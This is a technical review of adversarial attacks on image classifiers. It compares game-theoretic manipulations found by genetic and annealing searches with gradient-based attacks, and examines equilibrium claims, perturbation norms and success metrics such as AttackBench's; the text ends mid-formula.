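# Comparing game-theoretic adversarial manipulations with gradient-based attacks on convolutional networks and GANs

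## Classifiers, GANs, attacks and games: the background

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, or to the images from which the classifier learns, that makes the classifier give wrong answers. Researchers had demonstrated similar attacks on spam filters by 2004. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency (2025), two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks in 2013, by following the gradient of a suitable function. Most later attacks on images build on that idea. A smaller body of work starts from game theory. *Adversarial Deep Learning Models with Multiple Adversaries* (Chivukula and Liu, 2019) has an attacker and a classifier take turns, with the attacker searching for "adversarial manipulations" of the data that raise its own payoff. *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational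 Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker a generative model to search with. Comparing the two kinds of attack requires terms from both machine learning and game theory.

### What a convolutional classifier computes

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A 28-by-28 greyscale digit from MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Chivukula and Liu used, has 784 numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, because each pixel needs a value for red, green and blue.

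A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products, so the filter produces a high number wherever the image contains the pattern the filter matches, such as an edge. Later layers repeat the operation on the output of earlier ones, with a simple nonlinear function in between. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

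Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which is large when the correct class scores badly. The training program computes how fast the loss would change as each weight changes, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same calculation can be done for the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The resulting gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss rises as that value rises. An attacker can use these entries to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

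Small changes to the pixel values are enough because a picture has so many values. Suppose that every entry of the gradient for the 224-by-224 colour picture has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. Changing one value by 0.01 moves the loss by 0.00001. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.01, each in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, raises the loss by about 1.5. Changing them by the same amount in random directions would typically move the loss by about 0.004, because the effects would mostly cancel out. Real gradients are uneven, and adding up the effects this way is only a linear approximation. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in roughly this way, as a property of dot products in high dimensions.

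### Perturbations and their size

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original image x to get x' = x + δ, whose pixel values must still lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is an x' that the model gets wrong even though the correct answer has not changed.

The last condition matters because definitions of an adversarial example can disagree without it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions in use. The first requires only that the classifier's answer change, the second that the answer be wrong for the new image, and the third that it differ from the correct answer for the original. All three agree when the classifier got the original right and the change is too slight to alter what the picture shows, but they can disagree when the change is large. If an attacker redraws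 a 7 until any reader would see a 1, and the classifier's answer changes from "7" to "1", the new image meets the first and third definitions but not the second, because "1" is now the correct answer.

Researchers usually measure the size of δ with one of four norms:

- l0 counts the values that changed (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck).
- l1 adds up the absolute changes.
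- l2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- l-infinity is the largest single change.

Take an image of only four pixels and two possible perturbations:

| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The upper one is smaller under the l0 and l1 norms, and the lower one is smaller under l2 and l-infinity. Which of two attacks made the smaller change therefore depends on the norm. The l2 size that an l-infinity limit allows also depends on the size of the image. A limit of 3/255 on the l-infinity norm, about 0.012 per value, allows an l2 size of up to 4.6 on the colour picture above but only 0.33 on an MNIST digit.

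None of these numbers measures visibility directly. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on which noise was imperceptible. The resulting limits were 16/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 20 for l1, so what counts as "small" differs between norms. The usual norms may not be the best choices. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested norms from l1 to l2 and found that those between about l1.3 and l1.5 gave the best trade-off between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

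### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. The targeted goal is moderately harder. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked the most robust of their classifiers on three image collections at four resolutions, and recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change per value) needed to succeed on 90% of images. Averaged over target classes, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times as much error as untargeted ones, or about 1.5 to 2 times the l2 distance. With only two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong answer. This applies to the 2019 game paper, which describes its attack as targeted and works with two labels.

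Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Some black-box systems return a score for every class, while others return only the winning label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, treat these as separate kinds of knowledge and argue that loose descriptions of what attackers know have made published attacks hard to compare.

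An attacker can work without access to the model's gradient. If the model returns scores, the attacker can change the input slightly, see how the scores move, and estimate the gradient from the differences. If it returns only labels, the Boundary Attack can take a random walk along the border between two classes, keeping the steps that bring it closer to the original image. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses full access to it to craft an adversarial input, and tries that input on the real target.

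Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack changes images at test time, while a poisoning attack changes the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. The attacks in the game papers do not fit clearly into either category. Chivukula and colleagues call their attack poisoning, while Chivukula and Liu use the training data to search for a change and then apply it to test images as well. Error rates after poisoning and after evasion measure different things, even if both are reported as attack success.

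### GANs and variational autoencoders

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that resemble a training set. One network, the generator, turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image G(z). A second network, the discriminator, takes an image x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. In the original formulation, training adjusts the discriminator to raise the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones, and adjusts the generator to lower the same quantity. The word "adversarial" refers to this contest during training, not to attacks. A standard GAN assigns no class labels, so "misclassification" doesn't directly apply to it, and an attack on a GAN needs its own definition of success. A GAN-trained classifier, which is an ordinary CNN trained on a GAN's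 images, does assign labels and is a different target.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also links images to short codes, but it maps in both directions. Its encoder takes an image and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of a latent code. The program draws a code from the bell-shaped distribution these define, and the decoder turns it into an image. Training optimizes for faithful reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar images. A small step in the latent space can therefore alter a whole image coherently, for example by changing the slant of a digit, whereas a pixel-level perturbation would add noise. Because such a step can change many pixels at once, it need not be a small perturbation by any of the four norms. In the 2021 game paper, the attacker searches over the codes of a VAE that is separate from the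 classifier under attack.

### Games and the order of moves

In game theory, each player chooses a strategy and tries to maximise a number called a payoff, which depends on the combination of choices. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A constant-sum game, where the payoffs add up to some other fixed number, works the same way for practical purposes. Chivukula and Liu use both names for their game. In a variable-sum game, the total depends on what the players do, and both can gain or lose together.

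A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move first, and a follower sees it and responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small variable-sum game to show why the order matters. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

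| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player picks Up, which gives a higher payoff than Down whatever the column player does (1 against 0, or 3 against 2). The column player can work this out and picks Left, so each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If the row player commits first, the column player still answers Up with Left but does better answering Down with Right. The row player, as leader, therefore commits to Down and gets 2 instead of 1. The commitment must be binding, because once the column player has settled on Right, the row player would rather switch to Up and get 3. For the same reason, the Stackelberg outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

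Stackelberg and Nash equilibria give the same answer in finite two-player zero-sum games, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. That result assumes players can randomise. When each must make one definite choice, order can matter even in a zero-sum game: in rock-paper-scissors, whoever shows a hand first loses. Both game papers describe a Stackelberg game that converges to a Nash equilibrium. Their attacker settles on one manipulation and their classifier on one set of weights, and the 2021 game is variable-sum, so the result doesn't cover them and the convergence needs a separate argument.

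Papers also differ on which player moves first. In both game papers the attacker does, and the classifier responds by retraining. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) has the classifier move first, and proves that the equilibrium is the network produced by adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, keep the game but dispute its usual zero-sum payoffs.

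### Why "game-theoretic" and "gradient-based" are not opposites

An ordinary attack on a trained network can be treated as a game in which the classifier, as leader, commits to its weights and the attacker looks for the best response. A game-theoretic attack may or may not be gradient-based, since the first term describes how the objective is set up and the second describes how it is optimised. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, uses "gradient-based" in this sense.

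Chivukula and Liu come close to the same point when they set their method beside GANs. Both, they write, search for an equilibrium, but GANs do it with gradients and their own attacker does it with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate changes and keeps those with the highest payoff. (They also call the GAN's problem convex, which is not true in general of two deep networks.) All four combinations exist:

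| | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent stays fixed** | The usual white-box attacks | Boundary Attack |
| **Opponent responds** | GAN training, adversarial training | The Chivukula and Liu manipulations |

The manipulations and a standard gradient attack sit in opposite corners of this table, so comparing them changes at least two things at once. The attacker in the 2019 paper sees only the classifier's error and maximises a payoff that weighs this error against the l2 size of the change, whereas a white-box attacker has the model's weights. White-box attacks also handle size differently. As Cinà, Pintor and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, they look either for the largest error within a fixed perturbation limit or for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If one attack produces a higher error rate, the cause could be the objective,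 the optimiser, the access, the size of the change or the retraining. To credit the game with the difference, a comparison has to hold the other four equal, or at least report how they differed.

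## How the game-theoretic manipulations are produced

Chivukula and Liu developed their attack over three papers. The conference paper *Adversarial learning games with deep learning models* (2017) sets up a Stackelberg game between one attacker and a CNN on the MNIST digits. A genetic algorithm searches for the attacker's move, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium between the network's weights and the genetic operations. The 2019 paper keeps this game, adds a second search method and allows several attackers. The 2021 paper moves the search from pixels to the latent codes of a VAE.

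### The 2019 payoff

Each game in the 2019 paper involves two digits, such as 7 and 9. The lower digit is the positive class, and the attacker wants the CNN to misclassify it as the higher one. The attacker's move is α, an array of 3,072 values with the same shape as an image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The attack adds α to the images, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255.

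The game-theoretic method applies the same α to every image in a class, so all 7,293 images of the digit 7 in the data set receive the same change, whatever their slant or thickness. A standard gradient attack computes a separate perturbation for each image and can exploit that image's peculiarities. If it outperforms α at the same perturbation size, this may simply be because it uses thousands of perturbations instead of one. The closest gradient-based counterpart is an attack that also looks for a single shared perturbation.

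Chivukula and Liu define the attacker's payoff as

J(α, w) = 1 + λ · (1 − recall(w)) − ‖α‖₂

where w stands for the CNN's weights and recall is the share of positive-class images that the CNN labels correctly. The last term is the l2 norm of α, which the attacker pays as a cost. The number λ sets how much an error is worth relative to that cost, and most of the experiments use λ = 10. Because the game is constant-sum, the CNN's aim is to make J small. It has no influence over the size of α, so in practice it retrains to raise its recall.

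The paper's formulas add α to the entire data set, while its text describes changes to the positive class only. The difference doesn't affect recall, which ignores the negative class, but it can affect the F1 score, which the paper uses to report its results. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of images classified as positive that are positive), and precision can fall if the negative class, the 9s, is shifted too.

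The only feedback the search gets from the CNN is recall, a single number for the whole class. It gets no gradient and no scores for individual images. It has a lot of information about the data, though, because it runs on the labelled training images and starts from the mean image of the positive class. Its closest counterparts are black-box attacks that use error rates or labels.

### What the payoff is worth in numbers

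Whether an attack raises J at all depends on the scale of the pixel values. In one of the two searches, the default range for changes to a pixel value is −20 to 20. Random whole numbers in this range have a root-mean-square size of about 11.8, so adding one to each of the 75 values in a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours makes a change with an l2 norm of about 11.8 × √75 ≈ 102. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the same change has a norm of 0.40.

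The table gives J for this patch with λ = 10 and made-up recall values. The last column uses the payoff as printed in the 2019 pseudocode, which has recall in place of 1 − recall.

| Attacker's move | Recall | J, 0–255 scale | J, 0–1 scale | J as printed, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Patch | 0.70 | −98 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Patch | 0 | −91 | 10.6 | 0.6 |

On the 0–255 scale, the attacker does better by leaving the images alone, even if the patch would make the CNN misclassify every one. Total misclassification can offset a norm of at most about 10, which is a change of little more than one grey level when spread over the 75 values. On the 0–1 scale, the patch benefits the attacker as soon as it lowers recall by more than four percentage points.

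Chivukula and Liu do not state which scale the norm uses, and the evidence conflicts. Their step sizes are whole numbers on the 0–255 scale, and the pseudocode computes the norm of α without rescaling it first. But they report that λ between 10 and 15 worked best, which would be odd if the error term were too small to matter. They also add the constant 1 to keep the payoff positive, which only works if norms are small. Anyone who reproduces the attack has to pick a scale, and the choice changes the objective that the search optimizes.

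The cost also differs from the size of the actual change to an image. Most of an MNIST image is black, with value 0. The program resets negative values to 0, so a negative step in a black pixel changes nothing, but it still counts toward the norm of α.

The printed payoff in the last column would make the attacker prefer an accurate classifier. It is probably a misprint, since the equations and the text both use 1 − recall. The paper reports drops in F1 that fit this reading but don't prove it, because a large enough random shift would lower F1 without any search.

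### The genetic search

The genetic algorithm in the 2019 paper varies a population of candidates over many generations, and each candidate is a complete α. The steps are:

1. Train the CNN on the original images.
2. Create a population of random candidates around the positive class's mean image, with values between −255 and 255, and compute the payoff of each.
3. Take the candidate with the highest payoff, add it to the training images and retrain the CNN on the result.
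4. Select half of the population at random, giving candidates with higher payoffs a better chance (selection).
5. Pair up the selected candidates and swap a random rectangular patch between the members of each pair (crossover).
6. Add random steps of up to 50 in either direction to randomly chosen pixel values of each selected candidate (mutation).
7. Return the selected candidates to the population, compute all payoffs against the retrained CNN, and go back to step 3.

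The game ends when the attacker's payoff stops rising, which took at most 20 generations in the experiments. Populations of 3,000 and 9,000 worked best.

Selection here is weaker than in a standard genetic algorithm, which copies good candidates and drops bad ones. This version keeps the unselected half unchanged and returns the selected half to the population after changing it through crossover and mutation. Since a high payoff raises the chance of selection, the best candidates are the most likely to be changed. The search may still find better ones by chance, but the payoff does little to guide it.

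Selection in proportion to payoff also explains the constant 1, because sampling weights can't be negative. But the constant is too small to keep payoffs from going negative in the starting population. Random values from −255 to 255 give α a norm of about 8,200, or 32 on the 0–1 scale, so with λ = 10 the payoff is negative on either scale. The paper does not explain how the program handled negative payoffs.

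Because step 3 retrains the CNN, each generation of the attack faces a network that has just learned to handle the best α of the previous generation, whereas a standard gradient attack works on a fixed CNN. The final test, however, applies α to a CNN trained only on the original images, so α is tested on a different network from the one it was optimised against. A fair comparison would either give both attacks the same frozen CNN or retrain the CNN against both.

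Retraining after each move also differs from the game in the equations. The 2019 paper writes its Stackelberg game as a max-min problem whose solution is the α with the highest payoff after the CNN has retrained on that α. The program instead scores every candidate α against the CNN's weights from the previous round. To follow the equation, it would have to retrain the CNN once per candidate, or 3,000 times per generation with a population of 3,000. Its procedure is closer to alternating best responses, in which each player reacts to the other's last move.

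The stopping test in the pseudocode is also wrong. According to the text, the game continues as long as the payoff rises. In the pseudocode, it continues only if the payoff differs by less than 0.0001 from its previous value, which starts at 0. Any first payoff not within 0.0001 of 0 would therefore end the game before the first crossover. The experiments ran for up to 20 generations, so their code presumably used the correct test.

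### Simulated annealing and five attackers

The second search in the 2019 paper uses simulated annealing, which works on one candidate at a time. It makes a random change and always accepts the new candidate if the payoff rises. If the payoff falls by some amount d, it accepts the new candidate with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a temperature that decreases over time. The search can therefore leave a poor region early on by accepting worse candidates, but it becomes less likely to accept them as T falls.

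Each change adds random steps between −20 and 20 to some of the values in a square, 2 to 10 pixels wide by default. The square may touch only pixels that are non-zero in the mean images of both digits, which keeps the changes near the strokes. The temperature starts at 1,000, and the program multiplies it by 0.6 after every 50 candidates until it drops below 5, which gives 11 temperatures. The program also stores the best α found so far.

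These temperatures make sense only if norms are large. On the 0–1 scale, the whole example patch subtracts 0.4 from the payoff. Even at the final temperature, about 6, a candidate whose payoff is lower by 0.4 has a 94% chance of acceptance, so the search would be almost random throughout. On the 0–255 scale, the same patch subtracts 102, and the chance of accepting a loss that large falls from 90% at the first temperature to practically zero at the last. The annealing settings therefore fit the 0–255 scale, while the constant 1 and the useful values of λ fit the 0–1 scale.

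Chivukula and Liu describe the CNN as retraining in every round of the game, but the annealing pseudocode trains it only once, before the search begins. The pseudocode also never resets the temperature, so even with the stopping test corrected, all the searching happens in the first round, and later rounds only confirm that nothing has changed. If their program matched the pseudocode, the annealing attack is an ordinary black-box search against a fixed CNN and is directly comparable with other attacks of that kind. The genetic attack needs a comparison that accounts for the retraining.

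In the version with several attackers, which the paper calls a stochastic game, five attackers each play a separate two-player game against the CNN, using either search, and each produces its own α. The program then makes one manipulated copy of the data per attacker and pools the copies. It uses the pooled test data to test a CNN trained on the original images, and the pooled training data to train the retrained classifier. No attacker's payoff depends on what another attacker does, so they do not interact strategically. The stochastic game therefore amounts to five runs of the same attack, and a gradient attack would also need five runs to match it.

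### The 2021 attack: shifting latent codes

In the 2021 paper, the attacker trains a VAE on the training images and encodes each positive-class image as a vector of means μ and a vector of variances σ, with 50 entries each by default. The attacker then adds one shift to each vector and decodes the result:

x' = Dec(μ + αμ, σ + ασ)

The negative class stays unchanged. All positive-class images again share the same shift in latent space, but their pixels change differently because the decoder starts from a different code for each image. A shared pixel-level perturbation is therefore no longer an exact counterpart. The closest match would be an attack that moves every image by one common step in the same latent space.

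Decoding alone also changes an image, because VAEs usually reproduce images imperfectly, often with some blur. A CNN trained on sharp digits may therefore make mistakes on decoded ones even when both shifts are zero, and the payoff would count those mistakes in the attacker's favour without any penalty. Separating the effect of decoding from that of the shifts would require measuring the CNN's error on images passed through the VAE without any shift.

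Chivukula and colleagues give the attacker the payoff

J = error − λ · (‖αμ‖ + ‖ασ‖)

where the error is 1 minus the true positive rate, another name for recall, and the norms measure the shifts in the latent space. The cost therefore puts no direct limit on how many pixels change or by how much. The classifier has a payoff of its own, and the two payoffs add up to a constant plus λ times the attacker's cost plus the classifier's cost of retraining. This makes the game variable-sum on paper. Taken literally, the equation rewards the classifier for expensive retraining, because that cost enters with a plus sign. It makes no difference in practice, since the cost never appears in the algorithms and the classifier simply retrains to reduce its error.

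The search first subtracts the average latent code of the positive class from that of the negative class. It then tries changing one entry of the code at a time, always moving towards the negative class. The basic step is one-tenth of the distance between the class averages for that entry. Each trial adds a random multiple of this step, between 1 and 5 at first, to a running total, then adds that total to the entry's shift. Suppose an entry averages −0.4 for the digit 5 and 0.6 for the digit 8, so the basic step is 0.1. Even if every multiple is 1, the shift grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 over four trials, which brings this entry of an average 5 to the value typical of an 8.

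After trying every entry, the program keeps the single change with the best payoff. For each entry, it accepts a lower payoff at most once, and only if the error has gone up. It searches over the means while the variances stay fixed, then over the variances while the means stay fixed, and repeats. The paper calls this alternation "alternating least squares", although it solves no least-squares problem. It calls the search over entries "simulated annealing", although the search has no temperature and is a greedy search that changes one coordinate at a time.

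If the payoff has risen, the search on a single entry stops once the error passes 5, the alternating search once it passes 10, and the game once it passes 15. These thresholds must be percentages, since a fractional error can't exceed 1. If the game hasn't ended, the CNN retrains on the manipulated images together with the originals, and the attacker searches again. The genetic attack of 2019 retrains on manipulated images alone. As printed, the alternating search mistakenly leaves its loop before saving the shift that passed the threshold.

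An attack with such thresholds accepts the first shift that meets them, whereas fixed-budget attacks look for the largest error within a given size of change, and minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. The error a thresholded attack reaches therefore depends partly on a number chosen in advance. Chivukula and colleagues similarly write that the thresholds control how much adversarial data enters the test set.

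The value of λ also affects how large the shifts can be. The algorithm lists λ = 1, while the main experiments use settings such as λ = 50. With the error in percent, the penalty for a combined shift of size 2 is 2 points of error at λ = 1 and 100 points at λ = 50, which is as much as the attacker could gain by having every image misclassified. Since a VAE keeps its codes close to a standard bell curve, where one unit is one standard deviation, λ = 50 should confine the search to quite small shifts.

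### Whether the games reach a Nash equilibrium

All three papers present the final manipulation as part of a Nash equilibrium. This means that no other α would give the attacker a higher payoff against the CNN's weights, and no other weights would be better for the CNN against that α. A payoff that has stopped rising does not prove that either condition holds.

For example, in one round of the 2019 game on the 0–1 scale, the attacker finds the patch from the table, which lowers recall to 0.70 and earns a payoff of 3.6. The CNN then retrains. In the next round, the best α of the same size that the attacker finds lowers recall only to 0.80 and earns 2.6, and the game ends because the payoff has fallen. The payoff fell because the CNN had changed, so the drop doesn't show whether the attacker had run out of good moves. A longer search might find a better α, and the CNN might improve by retraining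 on it.

The 2021 pseudocode is further from an equilibrium. Its only exit, commented "Nash equilibrium achieved", occurs when the attacker's payoff has just risen and the CNN's error exceeds 15%. The CNN hasn't yet responded to the latest shift by then. A CNN later retrained on the manipulated images had a lower reported error, so the classifier could still gain by changing. The text gives a different rule, which ends the game when the attacker's payoff falls, but that rule has the same problem as the one from 2019.

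Alternating moves may not converge, even in a game that has an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier and an attacker who may change each feature by a fixed amount. As in the 2019 game, the worst-case perturbation is the same for every example of a class. Suppose that a feature averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and that the attacker can shift it by 0.2. The attack moves the averages to −0.1 and 0.1, so the classifier retrains and reverses its rule. The best attack against the reversed rule moves them to 0.3 and −0.3, and the classifier reverses again. Balcan and colleagues proved that this process never converges when there are enough such features and the classifier's weights carry a large enough penalty, although the game has an equilibrium in which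 the classifier ignores those features. Because a payoff can't keep rising around a cycle, a program that stops when the payoff no longer rises would halt partway through the cycle and wrongly report an equilibrium.

Some games of this type have no equilibrium. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker a payoff of the same form as in the 2019 paper, error minus λ times the average size of the change, and also capped the size. They proved that no Nash equilibrium exists if neither player can randomize. Because every change carries a penalty, the best attack moves only the images it can push to the classifier's border, and moves them no further than necessary. This leaves a strip beside the border with no images from one class. The classifier then does better by assigning the strip to the other class, but that change means the old attack is no longer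 the best one. Without the penalty, the attacker has no reason to leave any image alone, and equilibria such as the one in the linear game become possible.

Chivukula and Liu could reply that this proof doesn't cover their game. The attacker in Pinot and colleagues' proof chooses a separate change for each image, while theirs must use one α for all images. With fewer moves available to the attacker, an equilibrium might exist. At any equilibrium, the attacker's payoff must be at least 1, because the attacker can always set α to zero, which incurs no penalty and gives at least that payoff. λ times the error must therefore be no smaller than the norm of α. For the example patch on the 0–1 scale, this means the CNN would still have to misclassify at least 4% of the positive class after retraining on that patch. On the 0–255 scale, the patch can't meet the condition, because the error would have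 to exceed 100%. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 paper reports the size of its final manipulation, so readers can't check whether it meets the condition.

The 2019 paper could also make a weaker claim. It already concedes that its solution may be only a local optimum for the attacker. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) offers a more exact version, an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a stated amount by changing strategy alone. Under its assumptions, such equilibria exist for any amount above zero if both players can randomise. To support such a claim for the manipulations, one would freeze the CNN and rerun the attacker's search from many starting points, then freeze α and retrain the CNN, and report how much each side gained. A third option is to drop the Nash equilibrium and claim only a Stackelberg solution. *Achieve Optimal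 Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* distinguishes the two and proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists in its own games, where the classifier leads. Claiming a Stackelberg solution for the 2019 game, however, would require a search that anticipates the CNN's retraining.

The manipulations can still work as attacks, because an α that lowers recall on unseen images does so whether or not it belongs to an equilibrium. The claim about defence is less secure. According to the 2017 abstract, the Nash equilibrium leads to solutions that are robust to later manipulations, but this follows only if the attacker has no better move left. If the search stopped without reaching an equilibrium, a new search against the retrained classifier might succeed again.

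## Measuring attack success and perturbation size

Whether a new attack on the retrained classifier succeeds depends on the definition of success. The game-theoretic papers report F1 scores, while papers on gradient attacks usually report success rates or distances. These metrics measure different things, and only some can be converted into one another.

### Which images count

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal within a stated perturbation size. Papers differ in which images they include in the total. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues include only images that the classifier got right before the attack. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks classifiers of radar images, does the same and notes that the measure was previously called "error rate" and "fooling rate". *AttackBench* includes all images and defines robust accuracy as 1 minus the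 success rate. It therefore counts an image that the classifier got wrong before the attack as a success at perturbation size zero.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and 480 of those are still correct after the attack. The success rate on correctly classified images is 40%, because the attack caused errors on 320 of the 800. Under AttackBench's definition, the success rate is 52%, because 520 of the 1,000 images are misclassified after the attack. Robust accuracy is 48% under either definition. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy (the accuracy without an attack) times 1 minus the success rate on correctly classified images, which here is 0.8 × 0.6.

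The choice of which images to count can reverse a comparison. Suppose that a defended version of the classifier labels only 600 images correctly, and that 420 of them are still labelled correctly after the attack. The success rate falls from 40% to 30% if only images classified correctly before the attack count, but rises from 52% to 58% if all images do. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) requires a correct answer before the attack because accuracy lost through the defence would otherwise look like attack success. However, the 30% rate does not show that the defended classifier gets more images wrong overall. Readers can work out either rate from the other if the paper also reports clean accuracy.

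This conversion assumes that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified. An attack that perturbs each image separately can skip those images, but a shared perturbation changes every image in the class and may correct some of the misclassifications. If it corrects 30 of the 200 images that the undefended classifier got wrong, accuracy under attack is 51% instead of 48%, although the attack still succeeded on 40% of the correctly classified images. Computing a success rate for a shared perturbation therefore requires the classifier's prediction for each image before and after the attack.

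### Why a fall in F1 or recall is not a success rate

If a paper reports recall before and after an attack, readers can calculate a minimum success rate. For example, if recall drops from 0.98 to 0.70, the attack succeeded on at least 28.6% of the positive images that were classified correctly before (0.28 divided by 0.98). The true rate is higher if the perturbation also corrected some positive images, because those gains offset part of the loss in recall.

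F1 gives less information. Its formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the positive images labelled correctly, FN the positive images labelled as negative, and FP the negative images labelled as positive. In one of Chivukula and Liu's experiments, with the digits 2 and 8 and the genetic search, F1 fell from 0.8696 to 0.7023, or by about 17 points. If the number of false positives stayed the same, the CNN lost a net 30% of the 2s that it had recognised before. The success rate would then be nearly twice the fall in F1.

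The same fall in F1 could also occur with a success rate of zero. Suppose the two classes are equally large and the CNN initially misclassifies 13% of each. If recall on the 2s doesn't change but the CNN labels 61% of the 8s as 2s, F1 still drops to 0.70. The attacker, who wants 2s to pass as 8s, would have achieved nothing. Which case is closer to the experiment depends on whether the program added α to the 8s as well, which is unclear from the paper. The paper's F1 scores can't be converted into success rates without recall or the error counts.

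### From one size to the whole curve

Papers usually report a fixed-budget attack's success rate at one perturbation limit, such as 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. A minimum-norm attack produces a distance for each image, and papers usually report the mean or median. The median is the perturbation size at which half of the attacks succeed.

AttackBench points out that a success rate and a median distance can't be compared directly. The distances behind the median do give a success rate at any perturbation size, which is the share of images whose distance is no larger than that size. To get distances from a fixed-budget attack, AttackBench runs it several times on each image with different perturbation limits. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one limit that fails and one that works. It then keeps testing the midpoint between them. For instance,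 if an l2 attack succeeds at 1 and fails at 0.5, the next limit is 0.75. The benchmark allows ten such runs per image, which share a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model.

The mean distance is hard to compute fairly when an attack fails on some images, because those images have no distance to include. Averaging over only the successes makes an attack look better if it fails on difficult images. The median avoids this problem if failures are counted as very large distances and the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

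Even with complete data, the choice of summary can decide which attack looks better. Take five images, all classified correctly at first, and the smallest perturbation that each of two attacks finds:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| **Attack B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Attack B has the higher success rate at size 1 (60% against 40%) and size 3 (100% against 80%), while attack A has the higher rate at size 2 (80% against 60%). Attack B also has the smaller median distance, 1 against 1.5, but the mean distance is 1.8 for both.

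A curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size shows all of these success rates. Attack A's curve begins to fall at size 0.5 and reaches zero at 4. Attack B's curve stays at 100% until it drops to 40% at size 1, and it reaches zero at 3. Because the curves cross, neither attack is better at every size, and if a paper reports only one size, that size may favour its own method.

The area under the curve gives a one-number summary, and a smaller area means a stronger attack. If the classifier initially labels every image correctly, the area up to a cut-off equals the mean distance, with any distance beyond the cut-off counted as the cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, the area is 1.6 for attack A and 1.8 for attack B.

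### AttackBench's optimality scores

An area of 1.6 is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on how accurate and how robust the classifier is. AttackBench therefore compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which gets the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. In the example, its distances are 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and its area is 1.5. The score, called local optimality, is

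(ρ · ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − area of the best attack)

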